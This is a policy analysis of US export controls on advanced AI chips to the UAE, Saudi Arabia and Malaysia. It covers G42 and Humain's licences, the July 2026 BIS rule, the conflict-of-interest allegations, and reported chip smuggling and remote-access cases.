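Washington also obtained the concessions before it delivered the chips. Nearly two years passed between Xiao's announcement about Huawei and the November 2025 licence for G42's first 35,000 Blackwells. In October 2025, the first licences under the new agreement with the UAE still left G42 out, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. While it waited, G42 had a strong reason to avoid being caught with a Chinese partner.

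The concessions differed in how easily an outsider could check them:

| Concession | What an inspector could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Removing Huawei equipment | The makers of the servers and network switches in G42's data centres | Chinese equipment at related companies that connect to them |
| Selling Chinese shares | Who now owns the shares | A private agreement to sell them back later |
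| A board seat for Microsoft | Whether Smith sits on the board and sees its papers | Anything that managers keep from the board |
| Ending work with Chinese partners | Public contracts and joint research | Private transfers of software, data or advice |

Replacing equipment is the easiest of these to confirm, because an inspector can read the label on a switch, and G42 has done it partly in public. In October 2025 Cisco announced that it would assemble the technology for the secure computing environment that G42 was building to prevent misuse of advanced chips. The missile allegation falls in the last row, where the danger is greatest and an inspector would have the least to examine.

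As far as public accounts show, the bargain covered G42 but not the Emirati state's other ties to China. COSCO kept its terminal at Khalifa Port, the site of the suspected Chinese military project. Middle East Eye reported in November 2025, citing unnamed former officials, that American intelligence had also concluded that the UAE hosted Chinese military personnel at one of its own bases. According to the House committee, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, where Xiao has a leading role, had extensive links to Chinese universities that were under American export controls for military work. Washington had also complained that the UAE was helping Russia evade sanctions, and nothing public suggests that G42's promises addressed this.

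The Biden administration had some reason to ask for so little. A demand that the UAE end its military and commercial ties to China would have looked more like the F-35 conditions, which the UAE had refused. G42 could meet a narrower demand quickly, and that demand covered the machines that mattered most. But Sheikh Tahnoon controls many other companies, and G42's promise does not obviously bind them, as the transfer of the fund to Lunate showed. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, therefore urged American officials to ask what the Emirati government was doing to separate its other technology companies from China in AI.

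## The Abu Dhabi campus and the 2026 change in the UAE's legal status

G42 gave up its Huawei equipment largely to get American chips, and in May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to a plan that would supply hundreds of thousands of them. The licences came slowly, and by July 2026 G42 had received only a first batch. That month BIS changed the UAE's status under export law and let G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until April 2027.

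### The May 2025 agreement

Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the plan in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. G42 would build a ten-square-mile campus with five gigawatts of capacity, powered by nuclear, solar and gas, and run it with American partners. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, nearly half of the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE, so American cloud companies could serve much of Asia and Africa from the campus with little network delay. The two governments reserved the computing power for these companies and for "approved cloud service providers". The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and both governments would work to improve checks on customers' identities.

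The first gigawatt is a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE. Khazna Data Centers, a G42 subsidiary, is developing it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

The chip figures come from press reports and analysts. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reports that the deal gave G42 an import quota of 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would keep a fifth, and American companies would get the rest. The Senate Banking Democrats describe a preliminary five-year agreement, which would bring the total to 2.5 million chips. That matches Soliman's estimate of what five gigawatts would need, so the quota would have let the campus grow by about a gigawatt a year. SemiAnalysis calls the quota "guaranteed", but the two governments had not yet worked out the terms for shipping the chips.

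In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres for Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It had also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States overall, and its trade minister said in July 2026 that the investment was ahead of schedule. If the agreement covers only AI ties, then like the earlier bargain with G42, it does not limit the UAE's other dealings with China.

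### Why the licences took so long

The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule two days before it announced the campus, but G42 still needed a licence under the 2023 rules. In June 2025 American officials had not yet settled the security conditions or how to enforce the agreement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. In October Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that construction was on schedule while the export rules remained undefined. G42 was spending heavily on buildings it had no permission to fill, which strengthened Washington's bargaining position.

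Just Security attributes the delay to disputes within the American government. The Commerce Department pressed the UAE about its investment pledges, the State Department hinted at unease about handing over sensitive technology, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the UAE's relations with China. More Emirati investment could satisfy the Commerce Department, but it would not address the concerns about China.

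On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* did not list these requirements, but said that its Bureau of Industry and Security was "engaging with the companies" about them.

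The approval covered about a third of what G42 had reportedly expected for a single year:

| Reported promise | Chips | 35,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| G42's fifth, one year | 100,000 | 35% |
| Whole quota, one year | 500,000 | 7% |
| G42's fifth, five years | 500,000 | 7% |
| Whole quota, five years | 2,500,000 | 1.4% |

These shares leave out chips that American companies such as Microsoft imported under their own licences. They also count the maximum approved for G42, although Just Security found that only a "first batch" of unknown size had arrived before the July rule.

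Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, while Soliman's figure of 500,000 chips per gigawatt implies that they would fill one of about 70 megawatts. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE online. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* gives an expected total of about 100,000 Nvidia chips for that phase. G42's allowance of 35,000 chips could therefore have filled between a third and a half of the phase, and American partners would have had to supply the rest.

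Soliman saw the November approval as a precedent for how the United States would regulate AI exports, but for G42 it lasted less than eight months.

### What the July 2026 rule changed

BIS's new rule, published in the Federal Register, took effect on 10 July 2026. It moved the UAE to group A:5 from groups D:3, which covers concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, which covers missile technology. While the UAE was in those two groups, an American company could not, for example, use the usual licence exception for temporary exports to show certain drones at an Emirati defence fair.

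Leaving D:4 would normally have let most companies in the UAE buy advanced chips without a licence, as companies in Poland and India could. But in the same rule, BIS kept the licence requirement for chips going to the UAE unless the final recipient and all end users are on a new list of approved organisations.

The list also controls who can use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception for some military goods, satellites, and equipment for oil production and civil nuclear power.

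| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | STA goods | End date of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | None |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor | Licence, with a promise of favourable review | No | Not applicable |
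| Other companies | Licence | No | Not applicable |

BIS gave the Emirati armed forces the same access to chips as G42, but with no end date, though most public discussion of the rule has been about G42. A ministry cannot pass this access to a business, because BIS excluded state-owned corporations and government contractors. G42 therefore could not keep buying chips without a licence after April 2027 simply by acting as a ministry's contractor.

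BIS extended the American companies' approvals to their subsidiaries but did not extend G42's approval in the same way. The list names G42 Cloud Technology and Core42 but not Khazna, which is building the campus. Khazna's omission may not matter if it is only the landlord and another company receives the chips.

Purchasers and middlemen do not have to be on the list, so an unlisted reseller can handle chips on their way to G42. BIS also left G42's address blank, so the approval does not tie the chips to a particular building. Because resellers have taken part in smuggling before, an inspector would want to follow a shipment all the way to the data hall.

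Any other company in the UAE can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS expected the whole rule to remove only about 50 licence applications a year, saving $950 in paperwork. But a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips, as G42's did in November.

BIS worded the April 2027 deadline in two ways. In its explanation of the rule, it wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April, they will need to apply to keep their approval. In the regulation itself, it wrote that the approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives further notice. If G42 found American owners in time, it would keep its approval under the explanation, but under the regulation it would still need BIS to act. The regulation is binding, so the safer reading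 for G42 is that a sale alone will not be enough.

BIS did not define "U.S. company" either. The term could require American owners, an American headquarters, or just incorporation in the United States, which would be far easier to arrange.

### Did American oversight end?

The rule sets no limit on how many of the most advanced chips G42 can buy, as the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio* reported (Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). It also does not reserve four-fifths of the chips for American companies. BIS called the new access "consistent with" the May 2025 framework, so the 500,000-chip quota may survive in an agreement that neither government has published. *Il Foglio*'s claim that G42 had to become American within nine months is too strong, because G42 can apply for a new approval without changing its owners.

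Just Security wrote that the administration was "abandoning U.S. oversight of technology transfers" and that G42 could now buy chips without the security conditions on earlier shipments. That is largely true of new shipments to G42. Licensing lets BIS learn how many chips a buyer wants and set conditions before they ship, and BIS gave up both powers for the approved companies. The rule contains no security standard or reporting duty for G42's licence-free chips.

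BIS kept several controls after delivery, but all of them depend on someone noticing a breach. G42 needs permission before it can pass chips to an unlisted company in the UAE. Approval also does not override the separate bans on certain users and uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction. BIS can take a company off the list, and it has an officer in the country.

The monitoring system that G42 agreed to build would help with that, but BIS did not make it a condition of licence-free purchases. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee object that G42's role in the State Department's programme for securing the chip trade lets it shape standards it will later have to meet.

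Critics also say that the rule removed the limits on remote access by Chinese companies. Just Security argues that BIS had imposed those limits through licences, which G42 no longer needs. The rule does require every end user to be on the approved list, but American export law defines an end user as someone who receives and uses the goods. A Chinese company renting chips over a network receives no goods, so Just Security is probably right about chips that G42 bought without a licence in July.

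The gap seems to have lasted about four months. BIS's November 2026 rule requires licences for large Chinese customers of data centres abroad, and nothing in the July rule exempts the UAE from it. The gap probably had little practical effect, because the new campus had no working data hall at the time. But Khazna runs other large sites in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, and nobody outside G42 and the two governments can say who used them during those months.

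The approved list covers only recipients in the UAE, so Just Security's warning that G42 could now build some of the world's biggest data centres "at home and abroad" also needs correcting. A G42 data centre in Kenya or France would depend on the rules for that country, which the July rule did not change.

### The official reasons and the critics' reply

BIS justified the change mostly by the UAE's value as a partner. Besides the Emirati investments and trade controls, it cited the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran in 2026. It also noted that the United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, under the Biden administration. TNW, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sheikh Tahnoon had approached the White House directly after the war began.

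The timing suggests that the rule was at least partly a reward. Just Security draws the same conclusion and adds that officials wanted to restart stalled investments. The administration had some reason to hurry. Fourteen months after it agreed to a plan for hundreds of thousands of chips a year, G42 had received at most 35,000. Other governments considering dropping Chinese suppliers would have noticed the shortfall.

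Critics answer that Washington could have obtained more than this support in exchange for the July rule. The UAE made no visible concessions on China or Russia, and Just Security found no new Emirati security commitment. The UAE had already made its investment pledges in 2025, so they were not a new concession in return for the rule. A secret promise is possible, but BIS had little reason to hide one that would have answered its critics. Just Security also expects Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to seek the same terms.

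In one partly visible concession, Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would "become a U.S. company, mostly owned by U.S. investors". That would give American authorities more legal power over the company, and the April deadline gives G42 a reason to follow through. It is less clear how much control this would give them in a building outside Abu Dhabi.

### The World Liberty Financial investment

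Critics also suspect that private business influenced American policy, mainly because a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial. Trump and his sons had launched the cryptocurrency business in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, who later became Trump's Middle East envoy. The secret deal, dated 16 January 2025, was worth about $500 million. The Senate Banking Democrats, relying on press reports, write that at least $187 million went to Trump family entities up front and at least $31 million to the Witkoff family.

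World Liberty announced a second transaction in May 2025, the month of the campus agreement. MGX, which the Senate Banking Democrats say Sheikh Tahnoon owns and controls, would use World Liberty's USD1 token to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer holds the buyers' dollars in the meantime and can keep the interest. Bloomberg calculated that $2 billion would earn $80 million a year at a rate of 4%, with about $30 million going to the Trump family.

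G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board along with Xiao, according to the Senate Banking Democrats. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

The public learned of the 49% stake only at the end of January 2026, two months after the Commerce Department had approved G42's chips.

Helberg said at the February hearing that the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway, which is a plausible explanation for the November approval. Humain, a Saudi company, got the same number of chips on the same day, and an approved Emirati company might have obtained nearly as many under the Biden administration's diffusion rule. The Senate Banking Democrats list ten American decisions that helped the UAE, including the end of the diffusion rule. But that decision also lifted the planned caps on about 120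 countries, and large American companies had lobbied for it.

The July rule is harder to explain this way, because it gave the UAE alone a status that Saudi Arabia and Israel would also have liked. The UAE's help against Iran and the Trump family's income are both possible explanations, and a president could act on both. The public evidence shows a conflict of interest, but not that anyone exchanged chips for money. According to TNW, nobody had made a finding of misconduct by early September 2026.

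The investigation may go further now that Democrats have won control of Congress. The Senate report came from a minority, which cannot normally force companies or officials to hand over documents.

### Two finished buildings

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that Khazna has finished the first two buildings at the campus. They will provide the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the planned campus. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* says the site is entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and computing equipment before customers can use it. Khazna is also preparing to start the next phase.

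The opening has been delayed, though only slightly for a construction project in a war. In December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Emirati state fund Mubadala, promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June, the target had moved to the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Epoch AI had already predicted December, having noticed in late 2025 that a similar Khazna data centre in Ajman, another emirate, was running more than a year late.

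Epoch AI estimates that the two buildings will hold as much computing power as 253,000 H100 chips and cost $7.6 billion. That computing power is about five times what the diffusion rule would have let the whole country import under ordinary licences through 2027, but still far less than the two presidents announced. G42 said in October 2025 that the full gigawatt would take three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Epoch AI expected the full gigawatt around January 2028, but made that estimate before the war.

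The plan to spread the campus over several sites mainly affects the other four gigawatts, according to The Straits Times. G42 told Reuters, the newspaper's source, that work was progressing as planned.

Construction currently limits G42 more than export law does. At Soliman's figure of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, the two campus buildings and the 100-megawatt Ajman site have room for about 150,000 chips, and American companies will want much of that space. Any extra chips G42 stockpiled for later years during its licence-free months would lose value quickly in a warehouse. G42 will therefore still need most of the campus's chips after the April deadline, which leaves Washington with leverage.

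### Making G42 an American company

G42 has been looking for American money since the rule came out. In mid-July the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was considering selling shares to American investors, according to *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. In early September Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that G42 was in exploratory talks with possible investors about raising billions of dollars.

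Bloomberg then reported that executives had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies. Its sources said that setting up a new company in the United States was another option, and that G42 had not made a final decision. TNW quotes G42 as saying it does not comment on confidential discussions, and notes that this is not a denial. By early December, with four months left, G42 had not announced a sale.

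The American companies Microsoft and Silver Lake already own stakes in G42. Selling a majority stake would be a much bigger step, because Sheikh Tahnoon's Royal Group would have to give up control of a company that works closely with the Emirati state. A new American holding company might let him keep more influence, if BIS accepted it. The rule is vague enough to allow such a compromise, but also to let a later administration reject it.

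If G42 misses the deadline, it can ask BIS for a new approval or return to buying under individual licences, as it did in 2025. Oracle, OpenAI and Microsoft could keep filling the campus in the meantime, because their approvals do not expire. Washington can therefore refuse G42 without stopping a project in which American companies have invested, which makes a threat to refuse more credible.

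## Saudi Arabia and Humain

In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for the UAE's G42 and Humain, a Saudi company that was then six months old. Both countries were in Country Group D:4, and the department announced the same conditions for both companies. In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE to Country Group A:5 but kept Saudi Arabia in D:4. Because the two countries started from such similar positions, comparing them is a useful test of what earns a host better treatment.

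### A new company with large plans

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), which manages about $900 billion for the state, set up Humain in May 2025, just before Trump visited Riyadh. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who runs the government, chairs the company, according to the Milken Institute. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran the digital subsidiary of Aramco, the state oil company. Aramco has a 49% stake in Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

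Nvidia announced in May 2025 that Humain would install 18,000 GB300 chips as the first phase of a five-year plan for several hundred thousand chips and up to 500 megawatts. In November Humain raised its target to as many as 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, but some of those were for sites in the United States (Middle East AI News, *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*). Humain also agreed to build a data centre of at least 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

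Humain has suppliers other than Nvidia. Fortune (2025) describes a $10 billion deal for 500 megawatts of AMD chips and a partnership with Qualcomm for 200 megawatts. Both companies are American, so buying from them reduces Humain's dependence on Nvidia but not on the US government.

| Date | Step | Chips | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Plan for a first Nvidia order | 18,000 | Part of a planned 500 |
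| November 2025 | Plan for Saudi and American sites over three years | Up to 600,000 | Not stated |
| November 2025 | Plan for a data centre with xAI | Not stated | At least 500 |
| November 2025 | American licence | Up to 35,000 | 70–110 (estimate) |
| December 2025 | First Nvidia shipment arrives | Not stated | Not stated |
| September 2026 | Humain's Nvidia cloud in operation | 350–550 (estimate) | 1.1 |
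| October 2026 | Plan for an expansion with Nvidia | About 27,000 | Up to 84 |

The estimates assume 2 to 3.1 kilowatts per chip. The lower figure is Soliman's, and the higher one comes from dividing the October plan's megawatts by its number of chips.

The announcements overlap, so adding them together would exaggerate Humain's plans. The first 18,000 chips are also the first part of the partnership with xAI. The October plan also seems to include an older one. In September Humain said it would expand its Nvidia cloud from 1.1 to 35.1 megawatts by 2027, an increase of 34 megawatts (Ismail, *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*, 2026). In October it announced 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The remaining 34 megawatts match the increase announced in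 September.

### Why so little is running

Humain at first lacked permission to buy the chips, and Amin said in August 2025 that the purchase depended on the American government, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) reported that the first shipment arrived about six weeks after the licence was granted. But by September 2026 the Nvidia cloud was using less than 2% of the number of chips the licence allowed.

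Humain operates more than that cloud. It received 1,024 Qualcomm accelerators in early 2026, and its first AMD systems were running by the end of August. But construction is late. RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* reported Amin's promise that data centres in Riyadh and Dammam would open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each. In October, MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that Humain was still seeking a builder for a Riyadh site of that size. Work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea had begun only around the start of September.

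Money is also tighter than it was in 2025. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reported that the PIF wants its companies to rely less on the state. Humain is therefore preparing to sell shares to the public by 2029 and looking for investors in a $2.5 billion data centre fund. In November 2026 it signed an agreement to borrow up to $667 million from a Saudi state infrastructure fund. According to Nexithon Technologies, $293 million of this would buy chips for about 25 megawatts, and $373 million would pay for grid connections large enough for one gigawatt.

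Humain's licence covers only about 7% of the chips needed to fill a gigawatt. If Saudi Arabia builds the grid before it has the licences, it will have more to lose from an American refusal, much as G42 did when it constructed buildings without permission to fill them with chips.

### The kingdom's ties to China

China is Saudi Arabia's largest trading partner. The two countries traded goods worth about $107 billion in 2024, roughly four times Saudi trade with the United States, and the kingdom supplied about one in seven barrels of China's crude oil imports. These sales give Riyadh a lasting reason to stay on good terms with Beijing, but they do not by themselves give Chinese customers access to data centres.

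Saudi Arabia's military ties with China go back to the 1980s, when it bought Chinese ballistic missiles. Fortune reports that the kingdom also has agreements with China to transfer defence technology. The Pentagon raised these military ties, along with Chinese telecom equipment, when it assessed the sale of F-35s to Saudi Arabia.

In September 2023, Huawei opened a cloud region (a group of data centres that serves local customers) in Riyadh, after promising to invest $400 million in it over five years. Saudi companies and ministries can therefore rent computing from Huawei without importing anything. This gives the kingdom a fallback supplier that already has buildings and customers there, though it does not expose American chips to China.

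Universities are harder to assess. Researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) built an Arabic language model called AceGPT with two institutions in Shenzhen. The Financial Times reported in October 2023 that some people at KAUST feared the university's Chinese ties would prevent it from getting the American chips for its new supercomputer. BIS's 2026 rule on remote access depends on where a customer company has its headquarters, so it may not cover a Chinese scientist who works at KAUST and has an account there.

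Saudi state money has also gone into Chinese technology companies. In 2024 Prosperity7, Aramco's venture capital fund, joined an investment of about $400 million in Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer of language models. BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that it had helped modernise China's military. In May 2024 the head of Alat, a PIF manufacturing company, told Bloomberg that Alat would drop its Chinese partnerships if the United States asked. Alat still completed a $2 billion investment in the Chinese computer maker Lenovo in January 2025.

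Aramco's investment in Zhipu resembles G42's former stake in ByteDance, and it raises a similar question about Humain, because Aramco now owns nearly half of it. Washington pressed G42 to sell its Chinese shares, but Humain has publicly described only one promise about China, which concerns equipment.

Fortune reported that Aramco has spoken openly about using models from China's DeepSeek. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own machines without sending data to China. Aramco's use of them is therefore weak evidence about the danger to American chips, but it shows that a large Saudi company will mix Chinese software with American hardware when that suits it.

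### What Humain promised about Huawei

In October 2025, three weeks before the licence, Amin said he had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that Humain would not buy Huawei equipment. "In our case, I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

Humain's known suppliers are consistent with the promise. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* names Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm as the makers of the technology in Humain's sites. Cisco supplies the network that links the AMD chips, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). This matters because network equipment is Huawei's traditional business. There is no public report of Huawei equipment in a Humain data centre.

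All of this comes from announcements by Humain and its suppliers, and a company is unlikely to announce that it uses a supplier it had promised to avoid. An inspector could determine whether Humain uses such a supplier by looking at its equipment, as in G42's case, but public accounts do not mention an inspection of Humain.

Humain also gave up little by making the promise. G42 had to remove machines it was using, while Humain was a new company that had yet to equip its main sites, and Huawei could not have supplied chips on the scale Humain wanted. As Amin described it, the promise covers only Humain's own purchases. Aramco, the Saudi phone companies and the ministries remain free to use Huawei. A ban on Huawei equipment also does not stop a Chinese company from renting Humain's Nvidia chips, although the unpublished guarantees may do so. The customers Humain has named, which include xAI,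 the Saudi Ministry of Commerce and the Canadian AI company Cohere, are reassuring on this point.

### Why the UAE moved up and Saudi Arabia did not

Soliman, who also works for the consultancy McLarty Associates, told Hancock in September 2026 that Saudi Arabia "does not have that A:5 designation yet". No change had been reported by early December. In November, Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) listed Israel, the UAE and Qatar, but not Saudi Arabia, as the countries deepening their AI cooperation with Washington.

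The difference also affects American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets xAI send chips to its own site in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but xAI needs one for its site in Saudi Arabia. It would not generally need one in Malaysia, which BIS considers a diversion risk, because the November rule exempts American companies in the five countries it newly restricted. That exemption does not cover Saudi Arabia, which is under the older rule for group D:4.

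The war with Iran best explains the timing. Washington treated Saudi Arabia and the UAE alike in November 2025, the American campaign began in February 2026, and the UAE had its new status by July. BIS cited Emirati help in the war as a reason, and Just Security calls the UAE "a close and vocal supporter". The UAE also halted its trade with Iran. But BIS did not explain why it did not give Saudi Arabia the same status, and the Trump administration has rewarded the kingdom in other ways. Trump declared it a major non-NATO ally in November 2025, and his administration approved the sale of F-35s to it in September 2026. Given that sale, it seems unlikely that officials consider Saudi Arabia too unreliable for a change in chip licensing.

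The larger scale of the UAE's plans may explain why the change mattered more there. The Emirati plan involved 500,000 chips a year, while AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*, written in late 2025, called the Saudi strategy "somewhat more modest" and more focused on domestic uses. Oracle, OpenAI and other American companies were also waiting to fill the Abu Dhabi campus. Humain had less need for a faster route because it was far from using up its existing licence.

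Humain disputes that demand is weak, and Middle East AI News reports that customers use more than 90% of its Nvidia cloud, but that is easy to achieve with a few hundred chips. Humain also plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion that will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. It would have less reason to set that condition if it already had plenty of customers.

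Ownership is another possible reason. G42 has American shareholders and has reportedly promised to become mostly American-owned, while Humain belongs to the Saudi state and its oil company. Soliman thinks Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement. Yet BIS gave the Emirati armed forces licence-free access to chips with no end date, so state ownership alone cannot have ruled Humain out. Ownership could explain why Humain was not ready for G42's terms, but not why the whole country stayed in group D:4.

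Lobbying and private business may have helped the UAE. Just Security points to the stake that a firm linked to G42's chairman bought in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. But Saudi Arabia's PIF also put $2 billion into the investment firm of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, and a Saudi developer pays to use the Trump name on buildings in the kingdom. Both governments have also promised enormous investments in the United States. If private money made the difference, it must have done so through the amount or timing of the Emirati deal, and no public evidence shows that.

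Ties to China are the weakest explanation for why the UAE received better treatment than Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia sells China a great deal of oil and hosts Huawei's cloud, but American intelligence suspected that the UAE hosted a secret Chinese military facility, and G42, the UAE's main AI company, allegedly passed missile technology to China. A better argument for favoring the UAE is that American officials had examined G42 for longer than Humain. G42 had removed its Huawei equipment and undergone a CIA inquiry, while Humain had made promises but had barely begun to operate. BIS did not give this reason when it upgraded the UAE, although a government might well prefer to keep quiet about an intelligence inquiry.

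Most likely, the war determined when the UAE's status improved, and the size of the Abu Dhabi campus made chip licences the reward the UAE wanted most. If so, other hosts have learned that helping Washington in a war counts for more than avoiding Huawei. That weakens the incentive that led G42 to change its suppliers, because Humain made the same kind of promise and got no better status for it.

Just Security doubts that Washington can keep favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel. Saudi-UAE relations are also getting worse. Azhari (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Saudi Arabia tightens anti-crime oversight on UAE-bound bank transfers* that in August 2026 Saudi Arabia placed bank transfers to the UAE under checks meant for countries with a high risk of illicit money flows. Riyadh may therefore want equal status with the UAE for prestige, even if Humain has little immediate use for it. That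 would let Washington ask for something in return, such as limits on Chinese access across all Saudi state companies.

Congress may make an upgrade harder. Jensen Huang, the best-known promoter of Gulf chip sales, left Nvidia in November 2026, which gave supporters of tighter controls a new opportunity. Hancock (2026) reported in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to pass several chip-control bills, and that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, wanted such controls in the annual defence bill. Soliman told Hancock that Humain's deals with Nvidia would survive because they depend on agreements between governments.

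## Malaysia and the renting of chips to Chinese companies

Unlike Saudi and Emirati companies, Malaysian companies could order their chips without negotiating with Washington. Until 19 November 2026, BIS enforced a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia only if the buyer had a parent company in China or another restricted country. American officials suspect that some of the chips went on to China. Others stayed in Malaysia, and Chinese companies used them over a network, which was mostly lawful.

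### How Johor became a data centre hub

Johor, the southernmost state of peninsular Malaysia, lies across a strait from Singapore. Singapore is the region's main hub for data traffic, but it has little land and largely stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022. Companies could serve the same customers from Johor, where land and electricity were cheaper and signals still reached Singapore almost instantly. The Malaysian government also offered tax breaks.

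In 2021 Malaysia approved only RM1.25 billion of data centre investment, or 0.4% of all approved investment (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). In the first nine months of 2026 it approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) for data centres and cloud computing, 35.2% of the total (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). The 117 approved data centres could together draw up to 23,500 megawatts, more than peninsular Malaysia's peak demand in 2024, so many will probably never reach full size. Only 55 are operating, and the industry's current capacity is about 1,400 megawatts.

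People in the industry estimate that about half of this capacity serves the Chinese market. The figure is hard to check because Malaysian rules do not require data centres to disclose their end users. It also covers ordinary computing, such as running online shops and video apps for customers across Southeast Asia, so it does not mean that half of Malaysia's AI chips are used by Chinese companies. But those companies have had a strong reason to rent AI chips abroad since October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China.

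The Malaysian government has good reasons to keep both China and the United States as customers. China is its largest trading partner, while the United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, investing about RM60 billion compared with China's RM38 billion. "Ours is a trading nation; we welcome investments," Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in November.

### Chips that leave the country

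In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accused them of misleading suppliers about who would use the servers, in sales worth about $390 million. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and that investigators did not yet know whether the servers had stayed there. Singapore brought the case under its own fraud law, so a host country can punish some diversion without adopting American export rules if the diversion involved deception.

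American prosecutors have also brought cases involving Malaysia. In August 2025 they accused two Chinese citizens living in California of sending chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida over a route through Malaysia and Thailand that had allegedly carried about 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China.

Prosecutors may have found only a small part of the smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. SemiAnalysis has a far higher figure for the trade as a whole, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips having reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If they were all H100s, which need about 1.3 kilowatts each with their share of the server, there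 would be more than 1.1 million of them. That is more computing power than all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. Neither estimate shows how much of the trade went through Malaysia.

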